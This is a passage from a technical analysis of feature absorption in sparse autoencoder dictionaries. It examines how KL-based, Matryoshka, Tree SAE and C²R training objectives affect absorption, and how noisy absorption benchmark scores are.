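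### The same reconstruction has the same KL

Chanin and colleagues prove their result for squared error. Extending it to KL is a one-step inference from their proof, not a published result. In their proof, the reconstruction $\hat a$ equals the activation $a$ for every $\delta$. Inserting $\hat a$ therefore leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, so KL, like squared error, is zero for every $\delta$.

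| $\delta$ | Squared error | KL | Sparsity cost | Sparsity cost, unit-length decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

The variant that Braun and colleagues trained with squared error at later layers behaves the same way, because an unchanged activation leaves every later activation unchanged. Karvonen's mixture of KL and squared error also behaves this way. All of these losses keep a sparsity term, and in this model $\delta$ affects only that term.

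The inference can go further, because it needs neither orthogonal features nor perfect reconstruction. Take any dictionary with unit-length decoder directions $d_1$ for the parent and $d_2$ for the child. On an example of the child, the two latents fire at $z_1$ and $z_2$. Now move part of the parent's direction into the child's latent:

$$(z_1-\delta z_2)\,d_1 + z_2\,(d_2+\delta d_1) = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2.$$

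The reconstruction is the same as before, however good or bad it was, so its KL is also the same. With the new decoder direction rescaled to length one, the sparsity cost on that example changes by

$$z_2\left(\|d_2+\delta d_1\| - 1 - \delta\right),$$

which is negative unless the two directions coincide. There are two conditions. The parent's latent must fire at least $\delta$ times as strongly as the child's on every such example, or the new firing strength would be negative. The encoder must also be able to produce the new firing strengths without changing them on other examples. The encoder in the proof does this exactly, but in a real model, where directions overlap, it may manage it only roughly.

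*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for squared error by another route. Dorrell derives a condition that any locally optimal dictionary must satisfy when the loss is squared error plus a penalty on firing strengths, the decoders have unit length, and the firing strengths can take whatever values are best. One consequence is that no latent in such a dictionary fires only when another latent is active. A child's latent does this when the parent's latent has no gaps, so small changes can improve the pair unless the two directions are identical. After full absorption, the two latents never fire together, and such a pair satisfies the condition if each latent is off at least half the time. This holds in the example, where the latents fire on 20% and 5% of activations.

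### Dictionaries with a fixed number of active latents

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes end-to-end dictionaries trained on KL alone, with no sparsity penalty. Instead, a TopK rule limits how many latents can fire. The argument above doesn't apply directly to these dictionaries, because their loss doesn't include total firing.

A squared-error experiment by Chanin and colleagues shows that limiting the number of active latents can also cause absorption. They used 12 orthogonal features and a BatchTopK dictionary, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch so that an average of $k$ are active per example. Here $k$ was 2. (A figure caption gives $k=12$, but that would impose no limit with 12 features.) Ten features each fired independently with probability 0.15, the parent fired with probability 0.4, and the child fired on 60% of the parent's examples.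 The dictionary showed clear absorption even though it had no penalty on firing strengths.

The average number of features present is $10\times0.15+0.4+0.24=2.14$, slightly more than the two latents available, so a dictionary with one latent per feature has to leave some features out. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the child's examples need one latent for the pair instead of two. The average number of latents needed then falls to 1.90, which is within the two available.

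Under KL, the latent freed in this way can represent another feature, which lowers KL if that feature affects the output. So with a fixed limit on active latents, the KL term itself can reward absorption, but only when absorption is full. At $\delta=0.9$, the parent's latent still fires weakly and counts toward the limit. The same holds for a penalty that counts active latents, as in JumpReLU dictionaries.

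### Directions that the output doesn't need

Squared error treats an error of a given size the same in every direction. For a small error $e=a-\hat a$, KL is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)\approx\tfrac12\,e^\top F e,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly a small change in each direction changes the model's predictions. Those predictions include the ones at later tokens, which can read the activation through attention. An error in a direction that affects none of them costs nothing.

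Consider a feature that is present at strength 1 along a direction $u$, and ignore its interactions with other directions. Let $s=u^\top F u$ be the output's sensitivity to it. A latent that writes the feature at strength $z$ contributes

$$\tfrac12 s(1-z)^2+\phi z$$

to the KL-only loss. The best value is $z=1-\phi/s$ if $s$ is larger than $\phi$, and zero otherwise. With $\phi=0.1$, a feature with sensitivity 1 gets written at 0.9 of its strength, while one with sensitivity 0.02 gets no latent. Squared error has no such division: a penalty low enough to keep one feature of strength 1 keeps all of them, whether or not the model uses them.

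Adding a squared-error term $\tfrac12 w(1-z)^2$ changes the condition for keeping the feature to $s+w>\phi$. With $w=1$, the feature with sensitivity 0.02 returns to $z=0.9$. Karvonen's mixed loss adds such a term at the dictionary's own layer. The variant by Braun and colleagues adds it only at later layers, where dropping a direction is penalized to the extent that the direction would still be present.

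Braun and colleagues found a direction that behaves as this predicts. It accounts for more of the variation in the activations at layer 10 of GPT-2 small than any other direction. Replacing its value at every position after the first with values from other text changed the output by a KL of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions ranked by variation. Their MSE-trained dictionary still reproduced the direction faithfully. In the variant trained on KL and later-layer squared error, the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was 0.262 at those positions and 0.996 at the first position, where the direction takes extreme values. In their map of latents, a region of latents pointing away from this direction held 593 from the MSE-trained dictionary and two from the variant. The weight on later-layer error was low at layer 10 (0.05, against 2.5 at layers 2 and 6),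 which may be why training the variant did so little to preserve the direction.

First-letter directions could be in a similar position. In ordinary text, knowing that a word is "short" usually helps more in predicting what comes next than knowing that it starts with S. The letter matters for spelling, acronyms and alliteration, which are a small part of the web text that these dictionaries train on. This is a guess, and checking it would require measuring $s$ for each letter.

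The parent feature might also affect the output on some examples and not on others. Suppose the model uses "starts with S" for rare names but predicts from the word itself when the word is "short". A dictionary trained only on KL divergence could then have an S-latent that doesn't fire on "short" and a "short" latent that doesn't write any of the S-direction. No latent has absorbed the feature, but someone using the S-latent to find words that start with S would still miss "short", as they would under absorption. Dropping a direction in this way can also distort an absorption score.

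### KL can make partial absorption weaker or stronger

In the toy experiment with a varying parent, $\delta$ stopped at 0.78 because a higher value would have caused too much error on examples with a weak parent. When the parent's strength $m$ is below $\delta$, this error adds $(\delta-m)^2$ to the squared-error loss or about $\tfrac12 s(\delta-m)^2$ to the KL loss.

If the output barely depends on the parent direction, the error adds little to the KL loss and $\delta$ can move closer to 1. A KL-trained dictionary could then absorb more than an MSE-trained one, provided the parent still matters enough to get a latent. If the output is very sensitive to the parent, KL keeps $\delta$ lower than squared error does. The same applies to children that sometimes appear alone. Which of these happens depends on the sensitivity relative to the sparsity penalty, so the theory doesn't predict whether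 KL increases or decreases absorption for first letters, and this has to be measured in trained dictionaries.

Training on KL also lets a dictionary lower its sparsity penalty in a way unrelated to absorption, by shrinking every firing strength. GPT-2's later layers rescale their input, so a reconstruction that is too short can still produce nearly the right output. Braun and colleagues measured the ratio of reconstruction length to original activation length at positions after the first. For their KL-only dictionaries, the average ratio was 0.67 at layer 2, 0.31 at layer 6 and 0.15 at layer 10. For the MSE-trained dictionaries, the average was never below 0.91. Shrinking lowers the penalty a lot, but absorption still lowers it further. At a scale of 0.15, penalties of 0.300 without absorption and 0.271 with it become 0.045 and 0.041, so absorption reduces the penalty by the same proportion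 as before.

### HiPACE's boundary is about something else

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the sparsity penalty above which "absorption" gives a lower loss. They use the term for the collapse of child features into a parent direction, so the formula does not cover the kind of absorption discussed here.

In their model, the direction of child $i$ is $v+\alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent direction, $r_i$ is the part specific to that child, and $\alpha$ is the size of that part. On an example with $k$ active children, a dictionary can use one latent per child, which costs $\lambda k$ in active latents and leaves no error. Or it can use a single latent for $v$, which costs $\lambda$ and loses all the child-specific parts, for an error of $\alpha^2k$. The two totals are equal at

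$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2=0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. Above it, the single parent latent is cheaper.

In the "short" case, by contrast, the reconstruction loses nothing. HiPACE's alternative to absorption looks more like that case than its absorption does, since each child's latent writes the parent direction along with its own part and no parent latent fires. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't predict the phenomenon in the 2024 absorption paper. They describe it as a child's latent failing to fire on some examples, but the parent's latent is the one that fails to fire. They also link it to penalties on firing strength, but the BatchTopK experiment produced it without one.

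Their evidence also concerns absorption as they define it. The formula matched simulated data in all 30 settings they tried, with a largest error of 5.3%, but the simulation compared the same two costs that the formula comes from, so a close match was likely. Trained TopK dictionaries, a harder test, switched within one step of the predicted limit in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160M, their preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, where the theory predicted a negative one. They traced this to the size of the word families and developed a different measure, which had the predicted sign on new families (−0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11). Neither measure tests whether a parent's latent stops activating.

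The two kinds of absorption also respond differently to KL. HiPACE's boundary depends on a tradeoff between error and sparsity, so it moves when the penalty for error changes. If the output hardly distinguishes apples from pears, KL penalizes merging them less than reconstruction error does. In the two-feature proof, absorption improves sparsity without adding error, so switching to KL doesn't remove the incentive.

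### What the proof leaves out

The proof by Chanin and colleagues assumes orthogonal features of fixed strength, perfect reconstruction and a particular family of encoders and decoders. Full absorption is best within that family, but the proof doesn't rule out a better dictionary outside it. The family also requires encoder directions that differ from the decoder directions, so a dictionary forced to use the same directions for both couldn't absorb features in this way, whatever its fidelity term. The calculation is for latents, and splitting a model's weights into components would need a separate one because it changes what the sparsity penalty counts.

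The larger gap is between the minimum of a loss and what training finds. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 dictionaries on artificial data with squared error and a penalty on firing strengths. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and in some settings every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. Plascencia counted a merge when a latent's direction was close to a combination of two features, which is what a fully absorbing latent would look like. None of the dictionaries contained a merge, although merging is known to be optimal with two features, and none recovered the full set of features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents mostly matched no feature and fired 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and 3,300 further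 runs with a more common training method also produced no merges or full recoveries.

This is weak evidence against absorption, since a dictionary with few recognisable parent latents has little to absorb. It shows that the optimum for two features can be a poor predictor of what training produces with hundreds of overlapping features. Training did reach the solution the proof predicts in the four-feature experiment, which had far more dimensions than features.

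The gap may matter more for KL. Braun and colleagues trained pairs of dictionaries from different random seeds. The two dictionaries learned similar features when trained with MSE, or with squared error at later layers, but those trained with KL alone learned features quite different from each other. Many KL-only dictionaries apparently produce nearly the same output, and the sparsity term may not be enough to make training settle on the one with the most absorption.

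## How much do absorption scores vary among dictionaries trained only to reconstruct activations?

Absorption scores vary widely among dictionaries all trained on squared error, even within one layer of one model. They rise as L0 falls, rise with width in most architectures, and depend strongly on the architecture itself. A KL-trained dictionary could therefore show less absorption than a standard one just because it has a higher L0 or fewer latents. To show an effect of the objective, a comparison has to hold L0, width and architecture fixed and find a difference larger than the noise in the score.

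### Sparser dictionaries absorb more

Chanin and colleagues measured their ablation-based rate on the Gemma Scope dictionaries of widths 16k and 65k, at layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. The mean rate was higher in dictionaries with lower L0. *SAEBench* reports the same trend for its projection-based fraction, over L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Only the *SAEBench* score counts partial absorption, so the trend doesn't depend on counting it.

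Chanin and colleagues suggest that a low L0 pushes a dictionary to absorb common features such as spelling, which would otherwise take up a latent on many tokens. Leaving out the latent for a token's first letter frees 5% of the active latents for other features if the token has 20 of them, but only 0.5% if it has 200.

The rate rises even though feature splitting also increases at low L0, which adds main latents and should by itself lower the rate.

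Training at a high L0 makes the best latent for a letter fire on more words that start with other letters, so it isn't a full solution. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents had the highest F1 at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. These latents didn't match the probe's F1 in any dictionary. The best L0 also depends on the letter. Rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0 tested, while others peaked at around 30 to 50.

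### Wider dictionaries usually absorb more

The 65k dictionaries in the Gemma Scope sweep had more absorption than the 16k ones. *SAEBench* tested widths of up to a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and absorption again increased with width.

A latent for a specific word has to exist before it can absorb anything, and a wider dictionary has room for more such latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

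An editing experiment by Chanin and colleagues gives similar evidence without using an absorption score. They tried to make Gemma-2-2B misreport a word's first letter by setting the main latent for the true letter to zero and the main latent for another letter to its usual strength. This worked better with 16k dictionaries than with 65k ones, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. At layers 7 to 9, the best dictionaries shifted much of the model's probability to the new letter on average, but some words switched completely and others didn't respond at all. Absorption would produce this split, since removing the main latent does nothing to a word whose letter is stored elsewhere, but other flaws in the latents could also produce it.

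Some of the width effect in *SAEBench*'s dictionaries may come from training length. Because they were all trained on 500 million tokens, the average latent in a 65k dictionary fired about one-sixteenth as often during training as the average latent in a 4k dictionary with the same L0. A wide dictionary might improve with more data, so a comparison of objectives should match training tokens as well as width.

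### Layers, letters and other models

Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in the absorption rate from layer 0 to layer 17. The rate can still differ between neighbouring layers, so when comparing training objectives, the dictionaries need to come from the same layer.

Absorption rates also varied widely by letter, and different dictionaries absorbed different letters. An average over 26 letters can hide this variation. If a new objective lowers the average because two or three letters improved sharply, the improvement might not carry over to another dictionary, let alone to concepts other than spelling. Publishing the score for each letter would show whether a few letters account for the improvement.

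Chanin and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, to check that absorption isn't peculiar to Gemma Scope. For both models they trained dictionaries with a standard penalty on firing strengths, and for Llama they also trained some TopK dictionaries.

| Model (penalty-trained dictionaries) | Training tokens | L0 | Share of activation variance explained |
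|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 500 million | 25 to 50 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 500 million | 27 to 110 | 0.74 to 0.89 |

Absorption appeared in all of these dictionaries, but there are too few runs to rank the two architectures. Every penalty-trained dictionary used the same penalty coefficient, yet L0 varied across layers by a factor of two on Qwen and four on Llama. Changing the loss could shift L0 just as easily, so using the same coefficient doesn't ensure that the dictionaries being compared are equally sparse.

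### Seven architectures compared

*SAEBench* holds more of these choices fixed than any of the comparisons above. It trained over 200 dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, using the same text in the same order each time. The dictionaries had widths of 4k, 16k and 65k and target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. TopK methods reach these targets exactly, while methods with a sparsity penalty can only come close.

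The seven architectures all reconstruct activations but enforce sparsity in different ways. Besides TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, they include ReLU, the original design, which penalizes how strongly latents fire. P-annealing changes the form of its penalty during training to bring it closer to a count of active latents. Gated dictionaries use a separate gate to decide whether a latent fires. Matryoshka BatchTopK adds the nested reconstruction loss explained below.

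On Gemma-2-2B at width 65k, Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption and ReLU dictionaries had the most. *SAEBench* reports a 30–40% advantage for hierarchical dictionaries on absorption and one other metric. It plots one minus the absorption score against L0 without listing the values, and the percentage could mean several things. If the other architectures had an absorption score of 0.40, plotted as 0.60, a 30% advantage could mean a plotted score 30% higher (absorption of 0.22), a plotted score 0.30 higher (absorption of 0.10), or 30% less absorption (0.28). Any of these would be a large effect for a change that keeps squared error as the fidelity measure.

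Matryoshka's overall advantage across the benchmark's metrics was clearest at an L0 of 40 to 200. Above 200, it often did no better than other architectures. Its absorption worsened only slightly from 4k to 65k latents, less than that of any other architecture. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for wide, sparse dictionaries, where standard training produces the most absorption and Matryoshka training has the clearest advantage.

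Better reconstruction didn't mean less absorption. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka absorbed the least despite ranking fifth, and P-annealing consistently absorbed less than Gated although it reconstructed worse. A KL-trained dictionary that preserves the model's predictions unusually well could likewise have a high or low absorption score.

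These rankings may not hold on other models, since absorption followed different patterns on Pythia-160M. Raw scores probably generalize even less well. Dalili and Mahdavi's absorption fractions for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B are far apart, though those dictionaries differ in more than the model.

### How nested reconstruction protects a parent's latent

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller dictionaries. The smallest consists of the first $m_1$ latents, the next of the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. Bussmann and colleagues require each of them to reconstruct the activation alone:

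$$L = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \|a-\hat a_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux},$$

where $\hat a_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $L_{aux}$ is a standard extra term, weighted by $\alpha$, which keeps latents from going permanently inactive. The sizes can stay fixed or change at random from batch to batch.

The two-feature model of absorption shows what this does. Suppose a small inner dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's. When the child appears, the activation is $f_1+f_2$ and the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. The child's latent makes up the difference in the full dictionary but not in the inner one, whose squared error is

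$$\|f_1+f_2-(1-\delta)f_1\|_2^2 = 1+\delta^2.$$

The 1 comes from the missing child feature and doesn't depend on $\delta$. Absorption adds the $\delta^2$ to the loss, which it doesn't do in standard training. With a penalty $\lambda$ on firing strengths, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ becomes $p_{11}(\delta^2-\lambda\delta)$, where $p_{11}$ is the probability that the child appears. This is smallest at $\delta=\lambda/2$, or at full absorption if $\lambda$ is 2 or more.

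The table assumes that $\lambda=0.1$, that the child feature is present in 5% of activations, and that the parent feature is present without the child in 20%. It omits the constant error from the missing child.

| $\delta$ | Standard loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 0.05 | 0.0298 | 0.0299 |
| 0.5 | 0.0275 | 0.0400 |
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0750 |

Full absorption gives the lowest standard loss and by far the highest nested loss. The nested loss is lowest at $\delta=0.05$, so a little absorption remains. This calculation extends the proof by Chanin and colleagues and shares its assumptions.

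The protection against absorption works only if some inner dictionary includes the parent's latent but not the child's. If every inner dictionary that includes the parent's latent also includes the child's, the child's latent can always supply the parent's direction when the parent's latent doesn't fire, and the incentive to absorb returns. The incentive is even stronger if the child's latent comes first, because an inner dictionary with only that latent reconstructs best when the latent also includes the parent's direction.

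Training should usually put the parent first. In the example, a lone latent for the parent's direction removes an error of 1 on 25% of activations, an average of 0.25. A lone latent for $f_1+f_2$ that fires only on the child's examples removes an error of 2 on 5% of activations, an average of 0.10. The parent's latent removes more error whenever the parent appears more often without the child than with it, which is certainly true of "starts with S" and "short". Choosing sizes at random also helps, because a boundary will fall between most pairs of latents at some point in training.

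Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on 20-dimensional artificial data, where features formed a tree and a child could appear only with its parent. Both dictionaries had exactly as many latents as features. Parents' latents stopped firing when a child appeared in the standard dictionary but kept firing in the Matryoshka one, where each latent's direction closely matched one true feature and overlapped only slightly with others. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka dictionaries had a significantly lower absorption rate than the alternatives but left slightly more of the activation unexplained. The nested loss also makes training somewhat slower.

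Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean the loss of separate latents for child features, and they predict that Matryoshka training makes it more likely. Once an inner dictionary has a latent for the parent, each child's latent must improve reconstruction enough to outweigh its own sparsity penalty. In their model with two active children and $\alpha^2=0.25$, the sparsity penalty at which the children's latents disappear falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A dictionary can both protect its general latents and lose some specific ones, but first-letter tests detect only the protection of general latents.

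### Tree SAE and C²R

Two methods from 2026 also target absorption while keeping reconstruction error as the fidelity measure. In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, most latents have an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires. The loss resembles Matryoshka's in that each level of the tree reconstructs the activation together with the levels above it. During training, latents that have stopped firing move to parents whose examples still have a large reconstruction error.

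Under the firing rule, a latent can't fully absorb its assigned parent, because it can't fire unless the parent does. Partial absorption is still possible, since a parent firing at 1% of its normal strength satisfies the rule, so the nested loss has to discourage it. The rule also doesn't prevent absorption between latents in different parts of the tree. For example, a "short" latent assigned to a parent about size could still absorb "starts with S".

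Cao and colleagues compared several architectures on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24k latents and an L0 of 32 to 80.

| Architecture | Absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | baseline | baseline |
| Matryoshka | less than TopK at every L0 | worse than Tree SAE |
| Tree SAE | about the same as Matryoshka | better than TopK and Matryoshka |
| Matching pursuit | much more than TopK | best |

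The last of these picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, and is also designed for hierarchical features. An architecture designed for hierarchies doesn't necessarily absorb less. Tree SAE had less absorption than Matryoshka at 6k latents, but about the same amount at larger widths. Tree SAE seems to have clearly less absorption than TopK, but its gains over Matryoshka are mostly in reconstruction and in identifying which latents belong together. It also has many more latents that never fire.

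*C²R* adds a penalty to existing architectures to discourage latents with similar directions from being active together. The aim is to give each concept a single latent across a batch of samples. The paper reports less splitting and absorption on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, with no loss in reconstruction.

A penalty computed across samples could detect absorption that a penalty applied to one token at a time would miss, because under full absorption the parent's and child's latents never fire on the same token. Over a batch both latents fire, and in the two-feature model their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 under full absorption and 0 without it.

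In real cases, such a penalty may have less similarity to reduce. If the "short" latent and the main S-latent have only the first letter in common, their cosines of 0.12 and about 0.6 with the probe imply a cosine of only about 0.07 with each other. Many unrelated latents are probably at least that similar.

### How large does a difference have to be?

The scores in all of these comparisons could change if someone repeated the work with different random seeds. *SAEBench* can't show how much they depend on the training seed, because it has roughly one dictionary for each configuration. Its seven architectures, three widths, six sparsity targets and two models make 252 combinations, and the suite contains a little over 200 dictionaries.

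Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's evaluations. The first step was to score one Gemma Scope dictionary (layer 12, width 65k) five times with different seeds. Since the dictionary never changed, any spread came from the evaluation. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. For 95% confidence, Chanin multiplies this by 2.78, the value from the t-distribution when five runs supply the estimate of $s$:

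$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt2 \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

If two dictionaries are each scored once, their scores have to differ by at least this much before the gap is likely to be more than evaluation noise. The table gives some of the results.

| Evaluation | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
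| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last two evaluations delete latents and check whether a classifier loses only the information those latents should carry. With 50 latents, the minimum reliable difference for targeted probe perturbation is almost as large as the score.

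Training adds more noise to the scores. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three seeds each, and scored ten snapshots from every run. Only seven of the 34 metrics clearly distinguished differences between variants from variation between seeds and snapshots, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including one-latent sparse probing, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen the best one largely by chance.

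Another panel compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries with 50 or 100 active latents at 28 points during training. These dictionaries differ much more, and the metrics ranked them more consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.08. But when the two deletion-based evaluations removed 500 latents, their scores fell as training went on, which would suggest that training makes a dictionary worse.

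The audit excluded the absorption metric because, according to Chanin, it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. The audit therefore doesn't establish how noisy absorption scores are, and the thresholds in the table can't be used to estimate that noise. The 3.93 rule could be applied to absorption only after measuring $s$ for that metric.

The evaluation noise can be roughly estimated from the steps of the test. The original absorption rate is calculated from at most 200 misses per letter. Suppose the probe gets 2,000 words right for a letter, the main latents miss 1,000 of them, and half of those misses are absorptions. The true rate is then 25%, and an estimate from 200 sampled misses has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over 26 such letters reduces the standard error to 0.3 points.

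The choice of main latents also depends on how the words happen to be split between training and test sets. A latent that raises F1 by almost exactly 0.03 may join the main set under one split but not another. If it covers 5% of a letter's words, those words can switch between caught and absorbed, which changes the letter's absorption rate by up to 5 points and the 26-letter average by up to about 0.2 points. The noise from both sources is small compared with a gap like Matryoshka's.

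Training noise could well be larger. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. If "short" gets its own latent in one run and not in another, absorption will change too. Matryoshka training doesn't remove this variation. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that such training doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across runs or sparsity levels.

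If five training seeds gave an absorption score with a standard deviation of 0.01, two single dictionaries would have to differ by at least 0.039 for the difference to be distinguishable from training noise. An architecture effect as large as the one in *SAEBench* would easily exceed that threshold, but an effect of 0.02 or 0.03 from a new objective would not. Evaluating the same two dictionaries repeatedly wouldn't help, because only new training runs average out training noise.

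### Checking a score against known features

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Testing for that requires features that are known in advance, so Chanin's audit used SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026). The benchmark has 16,384 features, each a random direction. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees with three levels of branching, in which every parent has four children. A child can appear only with its parent, and two children of the same parent never appear together. Features vary in strength, and a few are common while most are rare.

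Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 latents on this data, covering five architectures at seven L0 values, and compared each dictionary's benchmark scores with how well it recovered the true features. Scores from one-latent sparse probing for single features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the accuracy of the decoder directions. Spurious correlation removal was a poor measure of recovery. At its standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than a perfect one built from the true features, and when 500 latents were removed, better dictionaries tended to score lower.

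The same data could test an absorption score, because its trees contain the structure that causes absorption. The features are ordered by level, and a dictionary of 4,096 latents should learn roughly the first 4,096 features. These include 3,968 parent-child pairs, while first-letter tests have only 26 parents.

For each parent-child pair, a researcher could take the activations that contain the child and check whether the parent's latent fires and how much of the parent's true direction the child's latent adds to the reconstruction. This measures the actual amount of absorption without using a probe to approximate the feature. Running the usual test on the same dictionaries, with probes and a k-sparse search for main latents, would show whether its scores rank the dictionaries correctly by absorption.

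Scoring the perfect dictionary would be a useful check. It absorbs nothing, so its score should be zero, but its *SAEBench* fraction may well be higher because the metric counts small contributions from unrelated latents. Its score would be a floor for interpreting the others.

A researcher could also add known amounts of absorption to the perfect dictionary. For a chosen parent-child pair, the child's latent would write a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent would fire that much less. Raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 would show how the score responds to partial absorption, and increasing the number of altered pairs would show whether the score tracks how widespread absorption is.

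An absorption score would need to pass such a test on several versions of the synthetic data, including some in which a child feature occasionally appears without its parent. When Chanin varied the design of the synthetic data within reasonable limits, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and the accuracy of the decoder directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

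## What can change an absorption score without changing how much is absorbed?

An absorption score depends on which latents the test picks as the main ones, how strongly they fire, and how much of the letter the dictionary reconstructs. A new training objective can change any of these, so two dictionaries can get different scores even though specific latents have taken over the same share of the letter in both. Experiments have shown some of these effects, while others have been inferred only from how the metrics work.

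### Different L0 and different numbers of live latents

Training on KL divergence can change L0 even when the penalty coefficient stays the same, and absorption depends on L0. *SAEBench* advises training each method at several L0 values between 20 and 200, with comparable baselines, because many of its scores correlate strongly with sparsity.

Correcting for a difference in L0 afterwards is risky, because absorption can either rise or fall with L0. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption falls as L0 rises. Dalili and Mahdavi found the opposite for dictionaries with 24,576 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. When L0 went from 60 to 240, the mean first-letter fraction rose from 9.1% to 32.4% for BatchTopK and from 17.9% to 52.1% for Matryoshka. For TopK, the fraction rose from 11.6% to 23.1% while full absorption fell from 22.0% to 17.8%. A correction based on Gemma could therefore have the wrong sign on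 GPT-2. It is safer to train SAEs with each objective at several L0 values and compare the curves of absorption against L0.

Matching L0 on ordinary text may not be enough either. *SAEBench* computes L0 on web text but tests absorption on single words. Except with TopK, a dictionary can use more latents on some tokens than on others, so two dictionaries with the same overall L0 may have different L0 on the tested words. This is an inference from the architectures, which could be checked by computing L0 on those words.

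A dictionary's width also includes dead latents, which never fire. If half of 24,576 latents are dead, the dictionary's effective width is 12,288. Narrower dictionaries usually absorb less, so an objective that leaves more latents dead could seem to reduce absorption. The number of latents that die depends on details of training. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that when latents were added to trained dictionaries, a strong penalty on firing strengths soon killed most of the new latents unless the penalty started low and rose gradually.

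### When the dictionary drops the letter

A KL-trained dictionary can leave out a direction that hardly affects the model's predictions. If it leaves out "starts with S" on some words, no latent absorbs the letter there, and the original rate counts those words the same way as words where the dictionary represents the letter correctly.

This invented example uses 100 S-words that the probe recognises. As in the "silver" example, the activation's projection on the probe is 10, a latent that represents the letter contributes 7.2, and unrelated latents add 0.8.

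| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | Dictionary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the main latent catches | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Misses with an absorbing latent | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Misses without one | 5 | 16 | 36 |
| Original absorption rate | 15% | 4% | 4% |
| *SAEBench* fraction | 28% | 28% | 46% |

A and B have equally good S-latents, and both miss 20 S-words. B's absorption rate is much lower than A's only because 11 specific latents no longer write the S-direction. C misses twice as many S-words as A but has a lower rate.

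The *SAEBench* fraction gives every miss here a score of 1, whether or not it involves absorption, so it can't distinguish A from B. It does penalise C, but most of the absorption it counts there didn't happen.

The model can still spell the 16 words in B's third row during the test, because the test adds the reconstruction error back and the letter is in that error. Some of the letter may also be in the decoder bias, a fixed vector that the dictionary adds to every reconstruction and that neither absorption metric counts. *Feature Hedging* describes a toy experiment in which a dictionary with one latent learned the more common of two independent features, and its bias learned the other at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency.

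These effects on the scores follow from the definitions. Reporting the misses that no latent explains would expose them.

### Measuring a changed reconstruction with the original probe

The probe's direction $p$ comes from the model's original activations. This is a reasonable standard for an MSE-trained dictionary, since training pushes the reconstruction towards those activations. KL training alone doesn't do this, so a latent's share of $a \cdot p$ may be a poor measure of how much of the letter it represents.

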